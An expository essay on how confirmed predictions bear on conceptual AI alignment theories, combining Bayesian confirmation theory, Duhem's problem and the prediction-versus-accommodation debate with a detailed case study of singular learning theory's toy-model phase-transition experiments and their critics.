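# Confirmed predictions as evidence for conceptual theories of AI alignment

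## What makes a confirmed prediction evidence for a theory

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training a model, changing something and measuring the result, but some of it is conceptual. A conceptual alignment theory is a general account, verbal or mathematical, of how AI systems learn, represent or pursue things. Its proponents think it is relevant to making such systems safe. Proponents of several of these theories have predicted what researchers would find in trained neural networks, and some of the predictions have come true. Philosophers of science have long asked how much a successful prediction should raise confidence in a theory, and they still disagree about parts of the answer.

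An engineer with a new training method can show grantmakers a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Someone with a theory of how concepts form in a network, or of what it means for a machine to have a goal, may have no benchmark or product to show for years, and grantmakers have to decide whether to renew the grant long before then. They can judge the argument and the applicant's reputation, and they can ask other theorists, many of whom share the applicant's assumptions. A confirmed prediction about a real network is one of the few checks independent of people who share those assumptions.

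### Three layers

A conceptual theory of AI alignment is usually a bundle of claims. The core claim is the general thesis that gives the theory its name. Bridging assumptions are the extra premises a researcher needs to derive a prediction about a particular network from the core claim. The bundle also includes the claim that the theory, if true, would help make AI safe.

Singular learning theory shows how separate the three can be. It is Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Bayesian learning spreads probability over all possible parameter settings and shifts it as data arrive. Engineers instead train networks by gradient descent, which starts from one setting and adjusts it in small steps to reduce the error. To use the theory to predict anything about such a network, a researcher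 has to assume that gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning in the relevant respects. This bridging assumption could be false even if all of Watanabe's theorems are correct. And even if the theorems and the assumption both hold, they might not help anyone spot a dangerous network.

Philosophers call bridging assumptions "auxiliary hypotheses". According to *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), they link beliefs to one another and to observations, and they can form a "protective belt" that absorbs some of the blame when an observation goes against the theory.

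### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how much a result should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, write the rule out for a theory T and evidence E. Dividing their formula by the matching one for "not T" gives:

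odds of T after E = odds of T before E × Pr(E if T is true) / Pr(E if T is false)

The fraction at the end is the Bayes factor. Suppose a grantmaker gives a theory a 10% chance of being true, the theory gives some experimental result a 90% probability, and the experiment produces that result. If the result had a 60% probability assuming the theory is false, the Bayes factor is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds that the theory is true rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and the grantmaker's confidence rises from 10% to about 14%. If the result had only a 10% probability assuming the theory is false, the Bayes factor is 9, the odds become even, and confidence rises to 50%.

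The theory, the experiment and the successful result are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in how probable the result was under the alternatives. Raising its probability under the theory would hardly help. Even if the theory had made the result certain, with a 60% probability under the alternatives the grantmaker would still have been only about 16% confident in the theory.

The denominator, which is the probability of the result if the theory is false, is harder to estimate than the numerator. The theory's proponents can work out what their own theory implies, but the denominator averages over every other way things could be, weighted by probability, including theories nobody has thought of yet. People who have spent years working on one theory are badly placed to estimate that, which is one reason to collect outsiders' forecasts before announcing a result.

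### Which claim gets the credit

Bayes' rule as written above treats the theory as a single hypothesis. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the classic objection to this in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (English translation 1954). He argued that a physicist can never test one hypothesis by itself, only a whole group of them.

One of Duhem's examples concerns polarized light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a polarized ray runs parallel to the plane of polarization. O. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected off a glass plate at 45° should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also relied on other accepted optics, including the assumption that the average kinetic energy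 of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's proposition by measuring brightness by the average potential energy instead. Duhem similarly read Foucault's measurement, which found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as counting against the whole system of optics that Newton and his successors had built on the idea of light as projectiles. Nobody could tell from the measurement whether the mistake lay in the projectiles or in some assumption about the forces acting on them. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to locate an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

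Duhem was writing about failed predictions, but successful ones raise the same difficulty. When a prediction comes true, the researcher learns that the assumptions together gave the right answer. The core claim may have been needed to derive the prediction, or the bridging assumptions may have been enough without it.

A small calculation shows how much the bridging assumption matters. Suppose a core claim has a 10% chance of being true, and one bridging assumption is independent of it. The predicted result is certain if both are true and has a 10% probability otherwise.

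| Probability of the bridging assumption beforehand | Bayes factor for the core claim if the result appears | Core claim after a success | Core claim after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1 | 50% | 1% |
| 30% | 3.7 | 29% | 7% |

When the bridge is solid, the experiment is close to a direct test of the core claim. When the bridge is shaky, a success raises the probability of the core claim much less, and it also raises the probability of the bridge, from 30% to 45%. A failure lowers the probability of the core claim only slightly. So if proponents can always blame the bridge for a failed prediction, a successful prediction also gives their core claim less support.

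There is still no agreed general way to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and its auxiliary hypotheses. In *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, Strevens (2001) argued that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution. He proposed another, which he believes could also lead to a treatment of ad hoc auxiliary hypotheses, which theorists introduce to rescue a theory from a particular failure. The figures in the table depend on how much someone trusted the bridging assumption before the experiment, and someone who decides this only after seeing the result can put the blame wherever they like.

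Bridging assumptions help derive the prediction, but the claim that a theory would help make AI safe usually doesn't. This raises the problem of irrelevant conjunction. On an older account of evidence, a result confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis and background knowledge together logically imply the result. If a hypothesis H implies the result, so does H joined to any compatible claim X. The result then confirms the conjunction too, even if X played no part in deriving it. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) call this a "free confirmational ride" for X in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*.

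Under Bayes' rule, a result can still confirm a theory combined with an irrelevant claim. Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that if adding a claim X to a theory H does not change the probability of a result, then any such result that confirms H also confirms H and X together. Their second theorem shows that the conjunction gets less support than H alone on two of the three usual measures of support, including the Bayes factor. For example, if the theory that rose from 10% to 50% is combined with the claim that a coin under a cup is showing heads, the conjunction rises from 5% to 25%. Its Bayes factor is about 6.3, compared with 9 for the theory alone. The probability that the coin is showing heads stays at 50% throughout.

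The mistake is easier to make when both claims are part of one named theory than it is with the coin. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's site, sets out the steps. If a result confirms H, it also confirms the combined claim "H and J", which implies J. If confirming a combined claim also confirms whatever that claim implies, then the result confirms J, and J could be any claim at all. Fitelson avoids this conclusion by accepting the first step and rejecting the principle that confirmation carries over to whatever a combined claim implies. A grantmaker relies on that principle when reasoning that an experiment supported a claim about safety because it supported a theory that includes the claim.

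In the alignment cases, the safety claim is rarely as independent of the core claim as the coin is. A false theory of how networks learn is less likely to be useful than a true one, so evidence for the core claim also raises the chance that the theory will help, but only by making the core claim more probable. Suppose a grantmaker thinks that the theory, even if true, has a one in five chance of leading to anything useful. Then no number of successful predictions about networks can raise the chance that it helps by that route above one in five. The probability that a grant will make AI safer depends on all three layers, and a typical experiment provides evidence about one or two of them.

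### Prediction and accommodation

A theorist can predict a result, or can fit a theory to a result that is already known, which is called accommodation. Most people feel that prediction counts for more. William Whewell thought in the 1840s that a theory cannot correctly predict something surprising by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that fulfilled predictions impress the uninformed, and that it was strange for scientific thinkers to give them much weight. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, puts Leibniz, Peirce, Popper, Lakatos and Kuhn on Whewell's side and Keynes among those on Mill's.

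Imre Lakatos's picture of science looks most like the three layers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes it, he thought of science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a "hard core" of propositions, which its members keep throughout, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust to reconcile the core with the data. Lakatos thought adjusting the belt was normal, but he also wanted each new version to predict some fact that nobody expected, and some of those predictions to be confirmed. He considered a programme pseudoscientific to the extent that it only patched its belt after each surprise.

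John Worrall explains more exactly what goes wrong with patching. A core theory often leaves some quantities open, and scientists use data to fill them in. In his example, light from a sodium arc passes through two slits and makes a pattern of bright and dark fringes. The wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can calculate it from the fringes. The wave theory with that wavelength added then fits the fringes perfectly. This fit supports the more specific version of the theory only for someone who already has reason to believe the wave theory, and it adds no support for the wave theory itself. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. If the physicist then uses the same wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, the result supports the wave theory itself, and the confirmation is unconditional. Worrall applies the same distinction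 to creationism. If a creationist adds the fossils to the story of creation, they support the amended story only on the assumption that creation happened, and they give no support to creation itself.

Some results follow from a theory's core idea without any adjustment to fit the data. Planets sometimes appear to reverse course across the sky. Copernicus's core idea implies this, because observers on a moving Earth periodically pass other planets. Ptolemaic astronomers had to add epicycles, circles upon circles, and adjust them to fit the observations. Both systems agreed with the observations, but on Worrall's account only the Copernican core got unconditional support from them.

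A result can be evidence for a theory whether it was found before or after the theory was proposed. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that classical physics did not account for. Einstein did not use the drift to construct general relativity, yet the theory gave the right figure for it, and Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, treats this as a clear case of confirmation by old evidence. Worrall asks whether the theorist needed the result to build the theory. For neural networks, that means asking whether the researchers used a training run to choose a threshold, a constant or a way of measuring, and then counted the same run in the theory's favour.

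Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the problem with accommodation is overfitting, or fitting a theory so closely to noisy data that it captures the noise. They imagine two scientists, Annie Accommodator, who sees all the data before proposing a theory, and Penny Predictor, who proposes hers after seeing part of the data and accurately predicts the rest. An overfitted theory would probably have missed the rest, so Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit. But if both propose the same theory, or if an outsider can score each theory directly for fit and simplicity, then the fact that Penny predicted some of the data adds no evidence. Their score is a measure of fit minus the number of adjustable parameters. Prediction helps when the outsider, like many people who award grants, cannot examine the theory or does not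 know how its author arrived at it.

Maher's argument is more about the predictor than the theory. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person about the last toss, because someone who was only guessing would have had one chance in 2⁹⁹ of getting the first 99 right, so she must have a method. Marc Lange replied by changing the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. The person who merely watched then seems about as trustworthy as the one who predicted, since anyone can see the pattern. *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, a later paper by Worrall, concludes that Maher's argument does not show that the order of theory and evidence matters in any scientifically significant way. A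 funder who is choosing people as well as theories still has some reason to care about a person's successful predictions.

The case against giving any weight to timing is strong. Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed before the data are seen usually has other reasons behind it, and that those reasons are what support it; a lucky guess gains nothing from having come first. Colin Howson made a similar point with probabilities. Two rival frameworks might each have a 10% chance of being true. One implies the result outright. The other has an adjustable parameter with ten equally likely settings, only one of which gives the result. A supporter of the second framework can accommodate the result by choosing that setting, and then report a perfect fit. But the second framework with that setting had only a 1% chance of being true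 before the result, so by Bayes' rule the first framework is now ten times as probable as the second, regardless of whether either was proposed before the result was known.

Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives an argument on the other side: data that came before the theory are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. The physicist Steven Weinberg made a milder version of the point when he noted that experimentalists know the theorist's prediction, while the theorist predicts without knowing the experimental result. The worry is greater when the same small group proposes the theory, writes the code and reads the graphs.

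The two sides disagree less than the debate so far suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the strong view, that prediction is better in itself, from the weak view, that prediction is a sign of some other virtue, such as a theory with few adjustable parameters or a reliable theorist. The strong view is hard to defend, but few people dispute the weak one, and it is enough for a grantmaker's purposes. A dated prediction is a useful substitute for checking a derivation when the reader can't do that, but it is much less useful to someone who can go through the derivation line by line and see what the data contributed.

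### Severe tests

Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, argues that evidence should be judged by the severity of the test, and that both sides of the dispute over prediction have focused on the wrong thing. A test of a hypothesis is severe to the extent that the hypothesis would probably fail it if the hypothesis were false. Mayo opens with two cases from the World Trade Center bombing of February 1993. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, but hardly anyone believed them because they had called after the news was out. Less than a week later, investigators used a piece of mangled steel from the wreckage to identify the man who had rented the van used in the bombing. They had also built their hypothesis from facts they already had, but it was convincing. The callers could have made their claims whether or not they were guilty, while an identification number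 on a truck chassis would be very unlikely to lead to the renter of some other van.

Mayo also gives an example of a hypothesis constructed to fit the data exactly. Someone averages the test scores of every student in a class, then hypothesizes that the class average is that number. The hypothesis was bound to agree with the data whatever they were, but it could hardly have agreed with them if it were false, so it has passed as severe a test as there could be.

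A test can also be weak when nobody knew the result in advance. Mayo discusses a study that compared a large number of infant training experiences, such as nursing and weaning, with later traits, such as nail-biting and adjustment to school, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some high correlations were likely to appear by chance, so a researcher who picks them out afterwards has tested very little. Work on neural networks carries the same risk. An experimenter can save a network at hundreds of points during training and track dozens of quantities across them, and some curve will probably bend near where a theorist hoped to see a bend.

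Severity and the Bayes factor are closely related, since a result that would be improbable if the theory were false makes the Bayes factor large. They differ because Mayo, who is not a Bayesian, considers how often the whole procedure would mislead, including the comparisons that the researchers ran but left out of the paper. Hitchcock and Sober object that she uses one definition of severity for cases like the class average and another for cases like the infant study; Mayo replies that both express a single idea. Her approach has an advantage for someone reading a report of a successful prediction, because it directs attention to things that can be checked, such as how many quantities the researchers measured and when they chose the one they reported.

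### Five questions

Any claim that an experiment has confirmed an alignment theory is open to five questions.

1. Did the researchers fix the prediction before they saw the result? A dated public statement is much better than a recollection. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, quote the philosopher Michael Gardner's remark that lying about having predicted a result seems akin to fabricating data. Honest people also misremember what they expected. If the result was already known, the thing to find out is whether the researchers used it to set one of the theory's dials.

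2. Did the prediction follow from the core claim? One way to tell is to take the core claim out of the derivation and see whether the bridging assumptions give the same prediction without it.

3. What did people who held rival views expect? If a serious rival also implied the result, the result cannot help anyone choose between the two. It may still count for both of them against everything else. Newton's physics and Einstein's both account for the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, and Worrall's verdict is that the wobble supports both theories and drops out of the comparison.

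4. Could the test have failed? This depends on what the researchers would have done with a different result. If they would have tried another network or another measure, or put the blame on a bridging assumption, then the theory was never in much danger.

5. Which layer did the test reach? Many experiments bear mainly on a bridging assumption, for instance that an idealized form of learning resembles the real one in a small network. Some reach the core claim. To test the claim about safety, someone has to use the theory to make a system safer and find out whether it worked.

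## A phase transition calculated in advance in a toy model

Singular learning theory (SLT) has an advantage over most conceptual theories of alignment because its core consists of proved theorems, one of which yields numbers that an experiment can check. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) used this theorem in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* to calculate how much data a tiny neural network would need before Bayesian learning switched from one solution to another. They then sampled the network's possible weights to check whether the switch happened at that amount of data. They also trained the network by gradient descent, and proposed a connection between gradient descent and Bayesian learning that no theorem guarantees.

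### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model turns each setting of its parameters into a prediction about data. In a regular model, such as a straight line fitted to points, different settings give different predictions. Much of classical statistics relies on this property. As data accumulate, a regular model's Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over parameter settings given the data so far, approaches a bell curve that narrows around the best setting.

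Neural networks break these conditions. A common building block is the ReLU unit, which passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Doubling the weights that lead into such a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it doesn't change the network's behaviour. A model whose parameters can vary like this without any effect is singular.

The doubling trick works almost everywhere in parameter space. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a coauthor of the paper, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that singularity would be a boring technicality if this were all there was to it. It is interesting because some solutions have more freedom than others. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. That freedom disappears once the network starts to use the unit.

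### Complexity as a rate of shrinking

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures this freedom. Take a solution and collect all the nearby settings whose loss, or error, is within a small amount ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this collection, and λ is the rate at which it does so:

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m−1)

The whole number m, called the multiplicity, adds a slow correction and is often 1, in which case the last factor drops out.

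Murfet's example has ten parameters. If the loss near a solution rises like a sum of ten squares, the settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's form a ten-dimensional ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε⁵, so the exponent λ is 5. If the sum has only eight squares, two parameters can change without raising the loss, and λ is 4. Dividing ε by a hundred divides the volume by ten billion in the first case and by a hundred million in the second. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises.

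Counting directions does not always work. Suppose a model with two parameters, a and b, predicts a × b × x, and the right answer is always zero. The perfect settings form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. At the crossing, changing either parameter alone has no effect on the prediction, but changing both does, so the number of free directions is unclear. The definition by volume still gives an answer, λ = 1/2 with m = 2, compared with λ = 1 for a regular model with two parameters. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to deal with points like this.

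In a reply to Skalse (2023), *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet described λ as the number of bits needed to refine parameters that are already almost right. He was correcting the easy mistake of thinking that a low λ means a large basin around a solution. By the volume formula, halving the remaining error takes about λ more bits, and the overall size of the basin affects only a constant term.

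### Why the posterior jumps

After n data points, the posterior weight of a setting is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n × loss). A setting whose loss is more than a few multiples of 1/n above the local minimum therefore has almost no weight. The total weight of the region around a solution is roughly exp(−nL), where L is the loss at the solution, times the volume of the settings within 1/n of it. That volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the total weight is the region's free energy:

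F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

The logarithm is natural, and c is the sum of the terms that grow more slowly than log n, including −(m−1) log log n and a term that depends on the prior. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability.

Now compare a simple solution A, with a higher loss and a lower λ, with a complex solution B, with a lower loss and a higher λ. With little data, A's advantage in the λ log n term can outweigh its worse fit. But n grows much faster than log n, so B eventually overtakes it. They are level when

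n × (L_A − L_B) = (λ_B − λ_A) × log n + (c_B − c_A)

The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. A free energy gap of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1, and a gap of 7 gives odds of more than 1,000 to 1. Settings between A and B usually fit worse than either, so the posterior doesn't move gradually through them. Instead, a moderate increase in data shifts most of its probability from around A to around B, which is called a Bayesian phase transition.

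The experiment could have failed to show the predicted transitions, because Watanabe's theorem describes what happens as the number of data points goes to infinity and doesn't guarantee that the formula is accurate with 600. Murfet told Filan that the neglected terms could have prevented the transitions even in toy systems, and that he and his colleagues had been sceptical a year earlier.

### Six inputs in two dimensions

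Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022 to study how a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Chen and colleagues used a version that compresses six numbers into two, then estimates the original six from those two. In each example, one input has a random value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. For an input x, the network outputs ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns and b is a list of six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that shows the direction in which the network stores one input.

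Four arrows at right angles let the network recover four inputs perfectly and ignore the other two. Adding a fifth arrow leaves some arrows less than a right angle apart, so switching on one input also produces a signal at outputs that should stay at zero. Negative biases cancel some of this unwanted signal. Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the average loss and proved that several regular polygons, with arrows of equal length evenly spaced, are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero and gradient descent slows down or stops. They catalogued 18 families of critical points.

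The paper derives λ exactly for three of these shapes. The 5-gon uses five arrows and leaves the sixth input unrepresented, and the bias on that input's output is negative. The 5⁺-gon is the same except that this bias is positive.

| Solution | λ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Here, λ is half the number of directions that change the loss. The 6-gon has 18 directions, but rotating the whole figure never changes the loss, which leaves 17, so λ is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the two coordinates of the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. That leaves 14 directions, so λ is 7.

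### The critical sample size

Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises λ by 1.5. If we ignore the constants, the two solutions have equal free energy when n / log n = 1.5/0.02055, or about 73, which gives n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues included one constant, which comes from their prior. The prior makes large weights less probable, and the 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so this constant adds about 2.75 to its free energy relative to the 5-gon. This moves the point of equal free energy to n = 601.

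They then drew samples from the posterior at a range of data sizes, using a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its probability. At each size they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each, keeping 3,000 samples per dataset. A program classified every sample by the number of corners in its outline and the number of positive biases. Since the program can mislabel a sample, they also grouped similar samples and inspected members of each group by eye. The most common shape changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700.

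An inconsistency in how the paper defines the loss complicates what looks like a striking success for the formula. The likelihood it gives for the model, and cites for the sampling, is proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), but the calculation of 601 omits the factor of ½. Including it would halve the difference in loss and move the crossing a long way.

| Convention | Constants ignored | Prior term included |
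|---|---|---|
| Squared error without the half | 445 | 601 |
| Squared error with the half | about 1,010 | about 1,317 |

If the sampling program also left out the factor of 1/2, the calculation and the experiment match, and 601 is an impressive prediction. If the program used the likelihood as printed, the correct prediction was about 1,317, around twice the sample size at which the 6-gon took over, and the agreement with 601 is a coincidence. The observed crossing fits the first possibility better, but if we use it to choose the convention, we can't also count it as a test of the prediction.

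The behaviour after the crossing fits the prediction less well. At n = 1,000, the formula behind the 601 figure makes the 6-gon about 1,700 times as probable as the 5-gon. But Chen and colleagues describe a run at that size in which 5-gons still formed a visible minor cluster and every chain visited shapes other than the 6-gon. A factor of one half in the log-likelihood would make the changeover more gradual, and chance differences between datasets could blur it.

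Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands the constant terms well either, and they assumed that the prior makes the main contribution. Near n = 600, an omitted constant of 1 would shift the crossing by about 55 data points. The formula more reliably predicts that a crossing occurs somewhere in the hundreds or low thousands, and which shapes take part. The 5⁺-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon but should never dominate the posterior, because the 6-gon is equally complex and fits better. In the samples, the 5⁺-gon stayed well behind. In a smaller version with five inputs, the posterior similarly moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and the 4⁺-gon never dominated despite fitting better than the plain 4-gon.

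### What the sampling tested

Treating the network as a regular model gives a different prediction. In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters at every solution, so the λ terms for the two shapes cancel. With the same prior term, the 6-gon should then have taken over at about n = 134, or 268 with the half included. It took over only after n = 600, which is evidence that the 5-gon's extra freedom matters.

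But it isn't strong evidence for the most distinctive part of SLT. Chen and colleagues note that more elementary methods can derive the free energy formula when a solution has the simple geometry of these two shapes. A Bayesian who didn't know Watanabe's work could have noticed that the 5-gon leaves three more directions free, counted the remaining directions and reached the same formula. The algebraic geometry is needed for points like the one where the lines cross, and the sampling tested only one exact prediction, which didn't involve such a point.

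The theorem's formula was already proved for infinite data. The open question was whether it also describes the posterior of the 18-parameter network after a few hundred examples, and it does, at least roughly. Below n = 400 the posterior spread out and the classification became unreliable, and at n = 4,000 the chains got stuck near their starting points, so the experiment covered a fairly narrow range of sample sizes.

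The calculation and the sampling appeared in the same paper, so there is no earlier dated prediction. But readers can check the derivation, and the losses and the two values of λ come from the network's equations. Knowing the result could have helped only in choosing the loss convention and the constants.

### Two staircases

Chen and colleagues also trained the toy model by gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, starting near a 4-gon to make transitions easier to observe. In a typical run, the loss stayed level, dropped suddenly, levelled off and dropped again. These sudden changes during training are called dynamical transitions. On each plateau, the arrows formed one of the shapes in the catalogue.

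During each run, the researchers also estimated the λ of the current weights by sampling nearby weights. Whenever the loss dropped, the estimated λ rose, so a graph of the two shows the loss falling in steps as λ rises in steps. Seven further runs, from a batch of 30 random seeds, had transitions, and λ rose as the loss dropped in all of them. Another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior at n = 100, also settled on plateaus at the loss values of known shapes.

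Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis to connect the two experiments. Under this hypothesis, when training takes a network suddenly from one solution to another, a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions also occurs at some sample size. Developmental interpretability, the research programme that uses SLT to study how structure forms in networks during training, needs some connection of this kind.

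The hypothesis predicts which way λ changes at a transition, but not when during training the transition will happen. The number of examples stayed at 1,000 throughout these runs, and at that size the posterior was already concentrated on the 6-gon while gradient descent was still moving among 4-gons and 5-gons. If the constants are ignored, a move to a lower loss has a Bayesian counterpart only if λ goes up, and λ did go up.

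That result was quite likely even if the hypothesis is false. Across the catalogue, shapes with lower loss generally have higher estimated λ, so most moves to a shape with lower loss would raise λ, whatever caused them. Researchers had also reported for years that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions first and add complexity in steps, especially in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear activations such as ReLU. Chen and colleagues discuss this literature. Someone who knew it could have expected λ to rise in steps without using SLT.

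By 2023, Elhage and colleagues had already described the toy model's polygons, its descending staircase of plateaus and sudden drops, and the changes in geometry that accompany the drops, so none of these were a surprise. SLT can still get some credit for explaining them, since Chen and colleagues did not tune the theory to those training curves.

The two experiments also overlap very little. Sampling confirmed the transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but that transition never appeared under gradient descent. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may happen there with a low probability at each step. The transition from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon did appear in training, but it should occur in the posterior at about n = 380, where they caution against drawing strong conclusions from the samples. They looked for antecedents mostly by comparing free energy curves, often using estimated values of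 λ. The curves suggested an antecedent for every observed transition except two, for which the analysis was inconclusive.

### The missing account of gradient descent

The most common objection to applying SLT to real networks is that it describes Bayesian learning, which nobody uses to train them. A posterior can shift its probability between regions however far apart they are, but gradient descent has to travel through the settings in between and may never cross a ridge of high loss. Chen and colleagues accept this and write that there is no necessary relation between transitions in the posterior and transitions during training. Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to training is not rigorously justified, and he told Skalse that he probably considered the gap bigger than Skalse did.

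Another participant in that exchange pointed to networks trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Some of these networks learn a general method and others only memorize the examples, which the commenter thought made no sense unless gradient descent is very different from sampling from the posterior. Skalse was less sure, because the memorizing solution has some posterior probability, so a sampler would sometimes find it too. The useful evidence would be whether networks memorize more often than the posterior implies.

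SLT's defenders reply that both kinds of learning depend on the same loss landscape, because its critical points determine both where the posterior gathers and where gradient descent slows down. Murfet's best example is the deep linear network. When training starts from small weights, such a network first finds a crude approximation that uses few independent directions, then adds more directions one at a time. According to SLT, the posterior goes through the same sequence. Murfet added that the theory of training is only partial even for these networks, and that extending the pattern to networks in general is a big leap.

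This reply makes the antecedent hypothesis plausible but doesn't explain why gradient descent goes through some of the available transitions and not others. A researcher can use the shared landscape to find where training can pause. But the order and length of the pauses depend on the slopes and ridges between those places, the learning rate, and the noise in training, none of which appears in the free energy formula.

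Skalse's main complaint was that SLT does not explain why neural networks in particular generalize well, that is, why they handle new data well after training. Murfet largely agreed that it doesn't yet, and said he saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse thought SLT would probably be useful for that, so the toy model tested the theory in an area where he already expected it to do well.

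A different criticism applies even to Bayesian learning. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts the theorems but argues that there may never be enough data for them to apply to large networks. In the worst case, the amount needed to guarantee the approximation grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. The theorems also require exact singularities, meaning directions in which the loss does not change at all, but in a real network many directions may change it only slightly. Vaintrob's example is a matrix whose importance is spread over many directions and tails off gradually. He reports that treating the weak directions as exactly free gives a prediction that fails badly, though he only sketches the mathematics. The toy model has 18 parameters and exact symmetries, so its success is compatible with his claims about large networks.

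### Later tests in small networks

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to add the missing prediction of timing. The paper proposed a rule for training similar to Arrhenius's law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to the height of an energy barrier. Under the proposed rule, the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between its start and its end. Neither SLT nor the antecedent hypothesis implies this rule, so its failure would be only weak evidence against them.

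The first test used networks learning addition modulo 53. Such networks sometimes "grok", meaning they first memorize the training examples and only later, often abruptly, become accurate on new ones. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked. A graph of the change in free energy against the logarithm of the time taken had the downward slope Lakkapragada was looking for, but the points scattered widely around the line.

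The second test used the toy model of superposition again, with 60 training runs. The line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards with a cruder method of detecting transitions that did not smooth the loss curve first, so the test neither supports the rule nor counts against it. As printed, the formula implies an upward slope if its temperature constant is positive, as it normally would be, yet Lakkapragada counted a downward slope as agreement. The rule also uses the difference between the starting and finishing states, whereas Arrhenius's law depends on the barrier between them. Lakkapragada leaves a way of measuring such barriers to future work.

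Three other experiments examined how estimates of λ grow as a problem gets harder. The estimates best matched theory for networks that multiply two matrices, where the exact value of λ is ½r(2d − r). Here d is the size of the input and r is the rank, the number of independent directions the network can use. With d = 100, this is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was about 87r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is about 13% too low. For autoencoders, which compress data and reconstruct it, the estimates rose almost perfectly in line with the dimension of the data, but no theory had predicted this.

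Estimates for polynomials came out lower than the theoretical value, which is about half the degree. Lakkapragada attributes this to restricting the inputs to a short interval, which supposedly lets different polynomials behave identically. That can't be literally true, because two different polynomials never agree at every point of an interval. A likelier explanation is that high powers of small numbers are tiny, so large changes to some coefficients barely affect the loss, and a numerical estimator can fail to distinguish a tiny effect from none. Vaintrob worries about this distinction between approximate and exact freedom, which here causes problems in one of the simplest models in statistics.

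## From sharp transitions to gradual stages in transformers

In July 2023, a few months before the toy-model paper appeared, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and other proponents of SLT set out what they expected to find in much larger networks in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They conjectured that most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions in training are phase transitions in SLT's sense. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in these transitions for them to organize the study of how networks compute. Researchers could then understand a finished network by following its transitions one at a time, as an embryologist explains an animal's organs by following their growth.

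They admitted that the scientific status of transitions during training is unclear, because phase transitions in physics occur in large collections of particles and a single training run is more like one particle. They still expected transitions in training to be connected to phase transitions in the posterior, because gradient descent and the posterior depend on the same loss landscape.

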